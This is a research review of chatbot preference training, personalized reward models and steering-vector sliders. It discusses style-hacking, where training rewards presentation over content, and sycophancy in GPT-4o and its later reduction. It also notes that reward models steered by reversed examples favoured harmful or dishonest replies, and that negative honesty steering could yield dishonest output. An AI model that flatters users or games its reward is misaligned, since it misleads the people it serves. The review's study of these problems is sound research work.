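The weights of a trained chatbot don't show what the training rewarded. To find out, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, left the weights unchanged and adjusted labeled features of the model's internal activity instead. They got these features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into a small number of active features out of many thousands. Researchers can often describe what a feature responds to, such as flattery or code formatting. The team then trained a small add-on that reads the model's activity at each word and turns features up or down so that the model favors the preferred reply in each pair.

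They applied this to two of Google's Gemma models, with two and nine billion weights, and used a language model to sort the features by their descriptions. "Style" features concerned formatting, lists and punctuation, and "alignment" features concerned ideas like ethics, safety and honesty. They then canceled the add-on's changes to one group at a time and measured the loss, which is lower when the model fits the preferences better.

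| Measure | 2-billion model | 9-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in style features' share of activity | +155% | +256% |
| Change in alignment features' share of activity | −44% | −54% |
| Loss before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Loss with the full add-on | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss without its changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss without its changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |

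Changes to style features accounted for over half of the smaller model's improvement, while changes to alignment features contributed about 1%. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", meaning that the model satisfies the preferences through presentation instead of better content. In the larger model, the shares were about 21% and 6%, and more than half of the improvement remained after the researchers canceled both groups, so most of what the add-on learned was something else.

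The add-on also damaged the models. The larger model's score on grade-school math fell from 76% to zero, while ordinary preference training raised it slightly. In a test of open-ended replies, its win rate against a reference model fell from 35% to 0.2%. When the team retrained the add-on without access to style features, the math score rose to 19% and the win rate to 6%. The training method had no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model, and Ferrao and colleagues suspect that this let the add-on push style features to extremes. Ordinary training may therefore depend less on style than their version did.

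The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgments, so the preference for formatting may partly reflect the models that did the judging. The study did not measure flattery separately and can't explain what happened to GPT-4o. It does show that a company could look for a superficial shortcut inside a model before releasing it, provided that the features' labels are accurate.

Ferrao and colleagues also tried a fixed adjustment, the same for every word, and it fit the preferences far less well than one that changed with the context. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to replace preference training with a few sliders, because a slider makes a fixed adjustment. That may suit a trait such as bluntness, but much of what people prefer in a reply depends on what they asked.

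### Better data and better rewards

Defenders of end-to-end training can reply that the April update went wrong because its reward was badly designed, and that OpenAI later fixed the problem with the same kind of training. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The card also notes that changing a system prompt is easy but has less effect than training.

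OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes a second case, an update made with more than 170 mental health experts that reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI has since added tests for emotional reliance and signs of delusion or mania to its standard pre-release checks.

Liu and colleagues argue that reward models are brittle mainly because their datasets are narrow or carelessly labeled. The smallest model in their new series, with 0.6 billion weights, averaged 70.9 across seven tests, about the same as their group's earlier model with 27 billion. Their new model with eight billion weights scored 82.6 on a test of whether style misleads the reward model, compared with 67.6 for the earlier model. All of these models used the plain Bradley–Terry rule, so neither larger models nor a new training formula can explain the gains.

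*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that asking which reply is better always mixes quality with agreeableness, and that no amount of such data can separate them. This is too pessimistic if it means raters can never do better, because a rater who checks the facts can reject an agreeable falsehood. The argument is more convincing as a warning against collecting more of the same ratings, because ten times as many thumbs-ups would only have measured users' taste for agreement more precisely.

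OpenAI's fix fits this narrower version of the argument, since the company added a separate score for sycophancy rather than relying on more ratings alone. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar remedy, which penalizes agreement with false beliefs just enough to stop training from increasing it. In the earlier example, subtracting half a point from agreeing replies would bring the rate of agreement back down from 97% to 20%. The penalty requires reliable detection of agreement, and a chatbot trained to score well may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

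OpenAI's figures may also miss subtler kinds of flattery if the score used to train GPT-5 resembles the one used to test it. The writer thezvi, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, found that sycophancy had improved but "still isn't great". Even so, a fall of around 70% in real use is strong evidence that preference training does not inevitably produce flattery.

But the fix depended on someone noticing the fault, naming it and building a way to measure it. Preference training can quietly improve or worsen qualities that nobody has named. The expert testers who felt something was off had no measurement to weigh against the favorable ratings.

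Better data also can't settle real disagreements between users. If 60% want blunt replies and 40% want soft ones, a perfect reward model will predict that split, but a single default will still disappoint one group. Ouyang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that companies could train models to adapt to the preferences of different groups. After the rollback, OpenAI conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised a choice of personalities. A company can also keep the shared training and learn a separate reward for each user.

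## Learning one user's weights on a few reward dimensions

A company can tailor a chatbot's rewards to each user without training a separate reward model for everyone. It trains one network on many people's judgments to score replies on several dimensions, then learns how much each new user cares about each dimension:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, φ is the shared list of scores and w_u is the user's list of weights. An ordinary reward model has a single dimension and gives everyone the same weight.

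Suppose φ scores a reply's brevity, bluntness and use of examples, each from 0 to 1. Ana's weights are 2, 1 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 1 and 2. Three replies to one question might score as follows.

| Reply | Brevity | Bluntness | Examples | Reward for Ana | Reward for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

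Ana should get reply A and Ben reply B. A single reward that averages their weights would score the replies 1.8, 1.4 and 1.6, so both would get A, the reply Ben likes least.

### Training the shared dimensions

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, find the dimensions by factoring a table of judgments with a row for each person and a column for each pair of replies. They look for a few weights per person and a few scores per pair that together reproduce the choices under the Bradley–Terry rule. A small network learns to compute the scores from the text, so it can also score new replies. The team starts from a standard matrix decomposition and penalizes large weights. Without either step, the results varied much more between training runs.

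The training data must record who made each judgment. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) fitted weights for each simulated user on the internal features of an ordinary reward model, which had been trained without this information. The fitted weights predicted the users' choices no better than the ordinary model did. Their theory also shows that, with a fixed set of raters, some error can remain however many judgments each rater gives, and only adding raters can remove it.

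Factorization also works best when several people judge the same pairs, and most public datasets lack this overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate many of the raters.

### Choosing questions for a new user

Once training has fixed φ, the log odds that a user prefers one reply to another are w_u · d, where w_u is the vector of the user's weights and d is the difference between the two replies' scores. The system can compute d, so only the weights are unknown, and it can find them with ordinary logistic regression, which computers solve reliably. Shenfeld and colleagues used eight dimensions in one experiment and six in another. A reward model trained only on one person's answers needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full performance.

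To choose the next question, the system keeps a running measure of what it has learned about the weights:

H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The sum covers the questions the user has answered, p is the predicted probability of one of the two answers, I is the identity matrix, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. H⁻¹ approximates the remaining uncertainty about the weights. The system asks about the pair with the largest dᵀH⁻¹d, which is the pair whose predicted reward gap is most uncertain.

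With β at 0.25, each of Ana's three weights starts with a variance of 4. Suppose Ana compares two replies that differ only in brevity, by 1, and picks the shorter one. The estimate of the brevity weight rises from 0 to about 1.04, and its variance falls to about 2.3. The other two weights still have a variance of 4, so the next question should compare replies that differ in bluntness or examples. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

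*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) assumes that users never make mistakes. Its method generates 20 replies to one request, then has the user compare the current favorite with the reply that could still beat it by the most. Each choice rules out every set of weights that contradicts it. This narrows the options quickly, but one careless choice can rule out the right weights. The method needs no training on other people's judgments because it describes replies with a general-purpose text model. It searches for the best reply to a single request, whereas Shenfeld's learned weights carry over to later requests.

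### Fifteen answers from real people

Shenfeld and colleagues first tested their method on 84 simulated users, each with two traits such as a taste for formal or concise replies. After 5, 10 and 20 answers, these users preferred the personalized reply to the original model's 77%, 83% and 85% of the time. Identifying one of 84 users takes only 6.4 bits, or seven error-free answers, so it makes sense that the win rate rose little after the tenth.

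They also used PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. A language model made new judgments for these people, based on their profiles. The personalized replies won 76.7% of comparisons with ordinary ones after five answers and 80.2% after ten. Replies that followed instructions the participants had written for a chatbot won 61.9%. Learned weights therefore seem to capture more than people's written instructions do, at least when a language model is the judge. The participants could not read the results and revise their instructions, as they could with a real assistant.

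The test with real people had 28 volunteers, though an appendix breaking down the results covers 25. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard or MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each compared 30 pairs of replies. The system learned a volunteer's weights from the first 15 pairs. In the other 15, without being told of the change, volunteers chose between a personalized reply and GPT-4o's standard one. They preferred the personalized reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging given that the system learned from only 15 answers per person and the dimensions came entirely from simulated users.

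However, the test did not include replies personalized for somebody else, so one revised default might have won just as often if, for example, most volunteers liked more engaging replies. Some volunteers chose the personalized reply almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent. The team suggests that its reward dimensions may have left out what the second group cared about.

### Retests on recorded human choices

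*LoRe* (low-rank reward modeling; Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is a similar method that can learn from raters who never judged the same pairs. It starts with an existing reward model that represents each reply by 4,096 numbers, and trains one additional layer to reduce these to between 2 and 50 dimensions. It chooses the number of dimensions by checking predictions on held-back judgments. Each user's weights are zero or positive and add up to 1, so a user can ignore a dimension but cannot count it against a reply.

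On PRISM's original human choices, LoRe predicted 71% of new users' other choices from fewer than four examples per user, compared with 61% for an ordinary reward model. This ten-point gain is surprisingly large, since four answers carry at most four bits of information.

A later retest did not reproduce that result. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) compared LoRe with their own method, VRF, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. (This Lee is not the exoskeleton researcher.) VRF represents each user by a range of plausible preferences instead of a single estimate, and it fills gaps in a new user's answers with patterns common to many users. If the dimensions that matter to a user favor different options in a pair, VRF moves its prediction closer to 50:50. The table shows the percentage of new users' choices that each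 model predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Ordinary model, Bose | LoRe, Bose | Ordinary model, Lee | LoRe, Lee | VRF, Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, simulated users with very diverse tastes | 86.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
| Reddit summaries, real raters | 64.3 | 66.7 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| PRISM, real users | 61.0 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

Bose and colleagues started from a reward model already trained on preferences, while Lee and colleagues retrained a small general model with 0.6 billion weights. This difference could explain lower scores overall, but it does not readily explain why LoRe lost its lead over the ordinary model. Lee and colleagues also had an interest in their own method doing well. Its lead over the ordinary model is only 1.4 points on PRISM and 2 points on the Reddit summaries, so the gain from personal weights may be small for real people with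 few recorded choices.

Shenfeld's method did worse in the retest. On the simulated users in the top row, it predicted 94.4% of choices for people in the training data but only 81.1% for new users, well below the ordinary model. However, the new users' answers came from a fixed set, so the method could not use one of its main strengths, choosing its own questions.

VRF's clearest advantage on PRISM was in calibration. Its predicted probabilities differed from how often people made the predicted choice by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the ordinary model. A system with well-calibrated probabilities could detect when its estimate is weak and ask another question or use the default instead.

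### Example comparisons instead of weights

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) steers a reward model with example comparisons instead of a weight vector. The model takes several comparisons as input along with the replies it has to score, and adapts to the standard the comparisons imply. For each reply, it produces a utility and a measure of how much evidence supports that utility. The utilities determine the probability that one reply is better than another, and the evidence determines how certain that probability is. Changing the examples changes the scores without retraining.

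On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two replies, the accuracy of Hong and colleagues' model rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. It needed dozens of examples to match an ordinary fixed reward model, which scored 70.2% without any. Adapting is more useful when standards differ. When the researchers reversed the labels in the examples, the model followed the reversed standard up to 89% of the time, even when that standard favored harmful or dishonest replies. A system that adapts this readily therefore needs separate limits on what a user's choices can change. The experiments used benchmark datasets with a shared standard, so they do not show how well the method would learn one person's taste.

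### Turning weights into replies

Learning the weights takes little computing time. Lee and colleagues' method takes 0.6 milliseconds per user once the language model has read the user's answers, while the methods that fit weights step by step take around 100 milliseconds. Most of the computing time goes into making the chatbot act on the weights.

The simplest way to use a user's weights is to generate several replies and send the one with the highest personal reward. Barreto and colleagues chose from up to 40 replies per prompt, using 32 learned dimensions and 30 examples from each simulated user. As the pool grew, the replies they chose beat those chosen by an ordinary reward model more often. But generating 40 replies takes about 40 times as much compute as generating one, and scoring them takes more. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 replies is on average 1.5 standard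 deviations above the mean, and the best of 40 is 2.2 above it. Quadrupling the number of replies thus increases the benefit by about 40%. The pool must also contain a reply the user would like. Shenfeld and colleagues could not retrain GPT-4o, so they had it revise its standard reply with various combinations of traits and picked the best revision.

As the model writes a reply, guided generation raises the probability of words predicted to lead to a higher reward. Shenfeld and colleagues did this with a seven-billion-parameter model on PRISM. This method avoids generating dozens of complete replies, but it requires extra computation at every step and access to the model's word probabilities.

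A company can also train a policy that accepts the weights as an input. Training uses a lot of compute because it has to cover many combinations of weights, but afterwards a personalized reply takes little more compute than an ordinary one. Bose and colleagues instead describe training one model for each dimension and blending the models' probabilities according to the user's weights. If one model gives a blunt reply 65% of the time and another 20%, an equal blend gives it about 40% of the time. With six dimensions, this takes six training runs, and every reply requires running all six models. Another option is to steer a model's internal activations, which requires no reward model.

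### A trait the dimensions leave out

Suppose Ben also wants replies to begin with their conclusion and gives this a weight of 2, but φ does not score it. Only reply C begins with its conclusion, so its true value to Ben is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, compared with 2.2 for B.

The system will never rank C first, however many answers it gets. C is exactly halfway between A and B on all three dimensions, so its predicted reward is the average of theirs, whatever weights the system learns. At best, Ben gets B, which is worth 1.3 units of utility less to him than C. If he could see both B and C, the Bradley–Terry rule with λ at 1 predicts that he would choose C 79% of the time.

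More answers can even increase the loss. Suppose the questions keep comparing B with C, and Ben usually picks C. C is also shorter and blunter than B and has fewer examples, so the learned weights favor those qualities. A has them to a greater degree, so the system predicts that Ben will prefer it to C. Ben then gets A, the worst of the three, and loses 2.7 units. More varied questions could correct the weights but could not reduce the loss below 1.3.

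Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) estimate such a loss for simulated students in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*. Their tutor can answer in six styles, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples or guiding questions. For each student, the system learns a weight for each style and one more for an automatic rating of how well the style suits the question. It starts from earlier students' preferences, as the Michigan team did with earlier exoskeleton wearers. Students compare two answers to each of 24 questions.

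The team measured how far the answers fell short of each student's favorite, excluding the shortfall that is unavoidable when showing two different answers. Their method removed 44% to 48% of the shortfall that came from choosing styles at random. The best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight, would have removed roughly four-fifths. Asking a student more questions cannot remove the remaining fifth. Some of it is noise in the simulated choices, and the rest reflects preferences that these seven weights cannot express.

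Robotics researchers have faced the same problem. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes any finite set of features as a truncation of all the rewards a person might have. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot detects which features a person's teaching has left unclear and asks about them. This works only for features already on the robot's list, so it would not help Ben. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) offers a better remedy by learning additional features from people's comparisons.

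The company first has to notice that a dimension is missing. If the system predicts Ben's choices poorly, the reason may instead be that Ben is inconsistent. Repeating a few questions would help distinguish the two, because consistent answers that the system still gets wrong suggest a missing dimension.

### Named and discovered dimensions

Designers who name the dimensions in advance can choose ones users understand, such as helpfulness or brevity, but may overlook something people care about. Factorization instead finds the dimensions that best explain the choices in its training data. These can include qualities nobody thought to name, though they may still miss a rare preference.

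The dimensions a system discovers also may not mean anything individually, because many different sets of dimensions produce exactly the same predictions. In the example, a system could replace brevity and bluntness with their sum and their difference. Ana's weights of 2 and 1 would become 1.5 and 0.5, and every reply would keep the same reward, so people's choices alone cannot show which version is right. With eight dimensions, each one could be a mixture of all eight qualities.

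Labels can make the dimensions easier to understand. Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the replies at the two ends of each main direction of variation and asked what distinguished them. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were close to the traits the team had used to create the simulated users. Real people's preferences may not separate into such clear dimensions.

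Adding dimensions can capture traits that a smaller set omits, but each one adds a weight to learn. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six dimensions. Barreto and colleagues simulated users with 13 hidden likes and dislikes and found that 32 learned dimensions worked well even when tastes varied widely. With ten examples per user, their model predicted about 70% of choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same examples in a prompt, did no better than chance, though newer models might.

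Making the dimensions easier to understand doesn't have to reduce accuracy. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), a reward model built from a few easy-to-understand components adapted better to new users than less interpretable alternatives. The test covered only five simulated users, with 50 examples each. None of these studies compared named and discovered dimensions on the same real people, so the expected advantage of discovered dimensions is still untested outside simulation.

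When the dimensions have names, users can see and correct their weights. Ana can see that the system has set brevity to 2 and lower it to 1 without answering more questions. If misleading comparisons have produced a weight that implies Ben dislikes examples, he can see the mistake and raise the weight. He can also see that the list has no setting for putting the conclusion first, although only the company can add one.

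A user learns very little from seeing that a discovered dimension has a weight of 0.7. They can judge sample replies, answer more questions or start again, but they cannot easily tell which weight is wrong. A label helps only if it is accurate, and a control labeled "formality" might also make replies longer. With Hong and colleagues' approach, users could inspect the example comparisons and delete any that no longer reflect what they want.

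Barreto and colleagues suggest adding designed features for agreed standards, such as safety and factual accuracy, to the learned ones. A company could then set the same weights on these standards for everyone and learn the other weights from each user's choices. This would give users who tend to pick flattering replies some protection from false ones, provided the accuracy score is reliable and has enough weight.

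## Chatbots with adjustable steering strengths

A company can give users a slider for a trait such as bluntness without training a reward model for it. A *steering vector* is a direction in a language model's internal activity that shifts one trait of the output when added as the model writes. The user sets one parameter, the *steering strength*, which multiplies the vector. Researchers have used this technique to adjust traits such as the price of the restaurants a chatbot recommends and how strongly it seeks a relationship with its user.

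### From contrasting examples to a slider

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers, called activations. To make a steering vector for bluntness, an engineer collects blunt replies and soft ones, runs both sets through the model and records the activations at one layer. The simplest of the recipes compared by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, subtracts one average from the other:

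v = average activation for blunt replies − average activation for soft replies

While the model writes a new reply, the program replaces the activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + d·v

where d is the steering strength. A positive d makes the reply blunter, a negative d makes it softer, and zero leaves the model alone.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose blunt replies average (3, 1) and soft replies average (1, 2), so v is (2, −1). If the activation for a neutral reply is (2, 1.5), a strength of 0.5 moves it to (3, 1), the blunt average, and a strength of −0.5 moves it to (1, 2), the soft average. A strength of 5 moves it to (12, −3.5), which is far from both averages.

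The vector captures everything that differs between the two sets of examples, whether or not the engineer intended it. If the blunt replies are also shorter, the bluntness slider will shorten replies too. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward et al., 2026) used GPT-4o to write 50 to 80 examples for each end of five scales, including one from suggestions for children to suggestions for adults. Half of the adult examples printed in the paper involve wine, beer or cocktails, so someone who moves that slider toward adults may get more suggestions about drinking than they wanted.

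### Why strong steering spoils the output

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separately measured how far a model leans toward a trait and how well it can still do its task. For each prompt, they took two matched answers, such as a favorable and an unfavorable restaurant review. The ratio of the answers' probabilities measures the leaning, and the sum measures the model's ability to produce a valid answer.

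Suppose a model gives the favorable review a probability of 3% and the unfavorable one 1%. The ratio is 3 and the sum is 4%. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.9% and 0.1%, the ratio triples to 9, but the sum falls to 1%. The model now leans more strongly toward praise but is also more likely to write something that isn't a proper review.

In experiments on two models with about seven and nine billion weights, the leaning (on a logarithmic scale) grew in proportion to the steering strength at first, then leveled off. The models were best at producing valid answers when the strength was near zero, and got worse as it grew in either direction. Past a certain point, moving the slider further therefore adds little more of the trait and makes the writing worse.

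Xu and colleagues attribute this to training, during which activations stay within a limited region and the later layers learn to turn activations from that region into text. A small push keeps activations in or near the region, while a large one, like the move to (12, −3.5), produces activations that the later layers never learned to handle. This explanation is a hypothesis, but curves derived from it closely fit the measurements. The same trade-off appeared when the team scaled up changes to the model's weights, so it is not specific to steering vectors.

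The usable range of steering strengths depends on the model. Bo and colleagues tried strengths from −30 to 30 on five small models and checked for a disproportionate rise in *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, which tends to rise when writing becomes incoherent. Two models worked well only between −10 and 10. The other three worked across the whole range, so their limits may lie outside it.

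Two steering vectors of equal length can change a model's word choices by very different amounts, so length is a poor guide to how much damage a vector will do. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore penalize a vector for how unevenly it changes the scores of possible next words. Raising every word's score by the same amount changes no probabilities, so it is not penalized. Their method searches for vectors that produce a high reward on a particular prompt, and its replies were the best on average in six of seven tests.

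A designer could use the same measure to make one step on the warmth slider change the text about as much as one step on the bluntness slider. But the measure is accurate only for small changes, and equal changes in probability may not look equal to a reader. None of these studies measured the just-noticeable difference for steering strength.

### Three ways to set one strength

Bo and colleagues had 14 people use a chatbot for four everyday tasks, each with one adjustable parameter. Gift shopping had a scale from budget to luxury, vacation planning from touristy to hipster, restaurant recommendations from Asian to American food, and meal planning from children to adults. Participants first rated their own preference on each scale from 1 to 10. They then did each task with a different version of the chatbot, stopping when they were satisfied or after five minutes. All versions were based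 on a Google model with nine billion weights.

One version had no steering, so people had to type what they wanted. Another had a slider from −100 to 100, which users could move at any time. In a third, a program estimated from each message how dissatisfied the user was and in which direction, and adjusted the steering strength accordingly. In the paper's illustration, the user rejects jewelry from Tiffany's as too expensive, the cost strength drops to −40, and the chatbot suggests homemade soap.

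The fourth version calibrated the strength by pairwise comparison before the conversation began. Suppose reply A uses a strength of −100 and reply B uses 100. If the person slightly prefers B, A moves to the midpoint, (−100 + 100) / 2 = 0. If the person then slightly prefers A, B moves to (0 + 100) / 2 = 50. Once the person finds the replies about equally good, usually after two or three comparisons, the chatbot uses the average of the two strengths, here (0 + 50) / 2 = 25.

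The team measured the result by comparing the meaning of each reply with that of Yelp reviews typical of the two ends of the scale. This measure is rough because it scores gift suggestions, for example, by how much they resemble reviews of expensive or cheap businesses, most of them restaurants.

| Measure | Slider | Calibration | Learning | Prompting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between strength and stated preference (points) | 27.8 | 41.4 | 50.1 | |
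| Strength on the same side of zero as stated preference | 86% | 86% | 57% | |
| Correlation of strength with replies | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.40 | |
| Correlation of replies with stated preference, 2025 version | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Correlation of replies with stated preference, 2026 version | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| People who rated it their favorite | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The slider came closest to people's stated preferences, but it had an advantage on this measure because someone who had just rated their taste for luxury at 8 out of 10 could put the slider in the matching position. Even so, people ended up 28 points from their own ratings on average. Some may have changed their minds after reading the replies, which would be a sensible use of a slider. Others may not have known what the numbers meant. One participant pointed out that the chatbot and the user may understand a term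 like "luxury" differently.

Calibration usually found the correct side of the scale but gave little information about where on that side a preference lay. If preferences were evenly spread and every answer were right, two comparisons would leave an average gap of 12.5 points. With the same spread, putting everyone at 50 or −50 and getting the side right 86% of the time would leave an average gap of about 36 points, smaller than calibration's 41.4.

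Mistaken answers are a likely cause, because the procedure cannot recover from an early one. If a person's ideal strength is 60, two correct answers lead to 75, which is 15 points off. A wrong first answer followed by a correct one leads to −25, which is 85 points off. Such mistakes are easy to make when a single reply represents each strength, since a person might choose A just because it mentions a restaurant they like. One participant's cost strength ended at −75, which is where two "slightly A" answers lead, and the participant then had to ask the chatbot for "reputable or designer options". A Gaussian process search, like those used for exoskeletons, would have treated the early answers as uncertain evidence instead of ruling out half the scale.

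Learning from conversation did about as well as making no adjustment. If preferences were evenly spread, leaving everyone's strength at zero would also produce an average gap of 50 points, and guessing the side at random would be right half the time, not far below 57%. The strength started at zero and moved in response to dissatisfaction, so it would stay near zero for anyone who accepted the first suggestions.

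### The odd result from calibration

Calibrated chatbots' replies best matched people's stated preferences, with a correlation of 0.59, but the calibrated strength hardly predicted the replies (0.04). Bo and colleagues suggest that the calibration was too coarse to capture preferences accurately. Coarse calibration could give a person the wrong strength, but it would not stop that strength from affecting the replies.

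A better explanation, which the team also discusses, is that people corrected the chatbot by prompting. For example, someone stuck with a budget setting could ask for designer brands, moving the replies toward what they want and away from what the strength would produce. But correction alone would not reduce the correlation to 0.04. If calibrated strengths had a correlation of 0.6 with stated preferences, and the replies depended only on people's preferences, the strengths and replies would still have a correlation of about 0.6 × 0.59 = 0.35, because both would follow the preferences.

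The gap between 0.35 and 0.04 could easily be due to chance. Judging by the published significance level, the team counted about 50 replies as separate observations, but each of the 14 people had only one calibrated strength and one stated preference. With 14 independent observations, a correlation of 0.04 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.50 to 0.56, which includes even the slider's result. The interval around 0.59 is about 0.09 to 0.85, so calibration's apparent lead over the other methods is just as uncertain.

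If people achieved the match by prompting, it is puzzling that prompting alone did so badly. Seeing contrasting replies during calibration may have helped people work out what to ask for. The team could check this explanation in its transcripts. If it is right, the first reply after calibration, before any correction, should follow the steering strength closely, and later replies should follow it less.

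The 0.40 figure for learning has the opposite problem. When a user complains that something is too expensive, the steering strength moves toward budget, but the model also receives the complaint and would probably suggest something cheaper without steering. The slider gives the clearest evidence that steering worked with real users, because people using it tended to leave their preferences out of their messages.

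### Favorites, effort and a changed account

People disagreed about which interface was best. Those who liked the slider wanted control, and one compared it to drawing a box around the options to explore. Those who preferred the chatbot that learned from conversation found it more natural and were glad not to make the choice themselves, though another participant said the displayed estimate of their preferences "felt judgy". Some liked calibration because it set their preferences in advance, and one compared it to an eye test. Others complained about the effort of setting it up.

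On average, people did not rate any of the three steering interfaces significantly higher than prompting for satisfaction, control or likelihood of reuse, but they expected all three to remember their preferences better. When Bo and colleagues compared each person's favorite with prompting, the favorite scored higher for satisfaction. This comparison favors steering, because the best of three noisy ratings will usually beat a fourth even if all the interfaces are equally good. Bo and colleagues report that nobody rated prompting highest, but their test result for likelihood of reuse (75%, p = 0.07) is what they would get if nine people out of twelve preferred their favorite to prompting. That suggests the other three preferred prompting to their supposed favorite.

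The paper also changed between versions. According to the 2025 version, everyone used prompting first, which would put prompting at a disadvantage if people improved with practice. According to the 2026 version, the order of all four chatbots was random, which contradicts the earlier account. The 2026 version also leaves out the first two turns of the prompting and learning conversations when comparing replies with preferences, to give the chatbot time to adapt. This raised both correlations, as the table shows. Differences in satisfaction between the interfaces are no longer significant in the 2026 version.

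### Several sliders at once

The 14 participants adjusted one trait at a time because the team worried that steering several at once would make the model unstable. In a separate test of two traits, the team chose the pair that overlapped least, cuisine and age. When steered at full strength toward both American food and adults, a model recommended The Slanted Door, a Vietnamese restaurant in San Francisco, and described its menu as "contemporary American dishes". Steering may not have caused this error, since small models often invent details, but a vector that changes which restaurants a model recommends could also change how it describes them.

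Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) tackled interference between personality traits in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, presented at the ICML conference. They worked with the five traits that psychologists commonly measure: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Part of the interference comes from overlap between the vectors. If the extraversion and openness vectors are each one unit long and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, adding four units of extraversion also adds two units of openness. A user who wanted only the extraversion would have to lower the openness slider, which would in turn reduce extraversion. To gain four units of extraversion with no change in openness, the user would have to raise the extraversion slider by 5.33 and lower the openness slider by 2.67, and few people would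 find those settings by moving one slider at a time.

The other part comes from how engineers usually make the vectors. For each trait, Hoppe and colleagues train a classifier to tell high-scoring text from low-scoring text using the model's activations, then use the classifier's weights as the vector. If the neuroticism classifier was trained only on unsteered activations, its vector may no longer point toward neuroticism once the extraversion slider has shifted the activations.

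To fix this, they train the vectors in sequence. They first make a vector for one trait, then add it to the model at random strengths and train the second classifier on a mixture of shifted and ordinary activations. The second classifier has to classify well at any setting of the first slider, so it must find a direction that depends little on that setting. The third classifier trains on activations shifted by both earlier vectors, and so on. They also pick each vector's layer automatically, choosing the one where high and low examples are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

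They tested the method by trying to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness in a model with eight billion weights. The model wrote free-form answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire, and GPT-4 scored them from 1 to 5.

| Measure | No steering | Vectors trained separately | Vectors trained in sequence | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (goal: higher) | 3.50 | 3.62 | 4.20 | 3.30 |
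| Neuroticism (goal: higher) | 2.88 | 3.10 | 4.1 | 2.92 |
| Agreeableness (goal: lower) | 4.00 | 3.61 | 2.62 | 3.83 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9.95 | 27.16 | 14.54 | 14.79 |
| Text quality score (higher is better) | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.055 |

The sequential vectors moved the three traits a total of 3.3 points in the intended directions, compared with 0.7 for vectors trained separately, and did much less damage to the writing. Scores on two general tests of truthfulness and common sense did not change. Steering at random layers hardly moved the traits, so the choice of layer also mattered.

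Hoppe and colleagues set each slider's limits so that perplexity rises by less than 50% and text quality falls by less than 25%. Shifting all three traits together nearly reached both limits, raising perplexity by 46% and lowering quality by 23%. The team acknowledges that the safe strength for each trait shrinks as more traits are active. Sliders with fixed end points could therefore be unsafe in combination even if each is safe alone, so an interface would need to shorten the remaining sliders as the user moves the first ones.

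The test also covers very little of what a chatbot does. Each answer was a sentence of under 15 words in which the model described itself, and a model that calls itself talkative may not talk more. Some steered answers were caricatures, as when the model responded to a statement about having few artistic interests by calling itself "a total diva". Nobody used the sliders to find a personality they liked, so the study shows that engineers can shift several traits together but not that users would want to.

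Steering also works in reverse, so a slider for honesty could produce dishonest replies at a negative strength. Bo and colleagues note that a scale can stop at zero. A company would have to decide separately for each trait whether its scale should.

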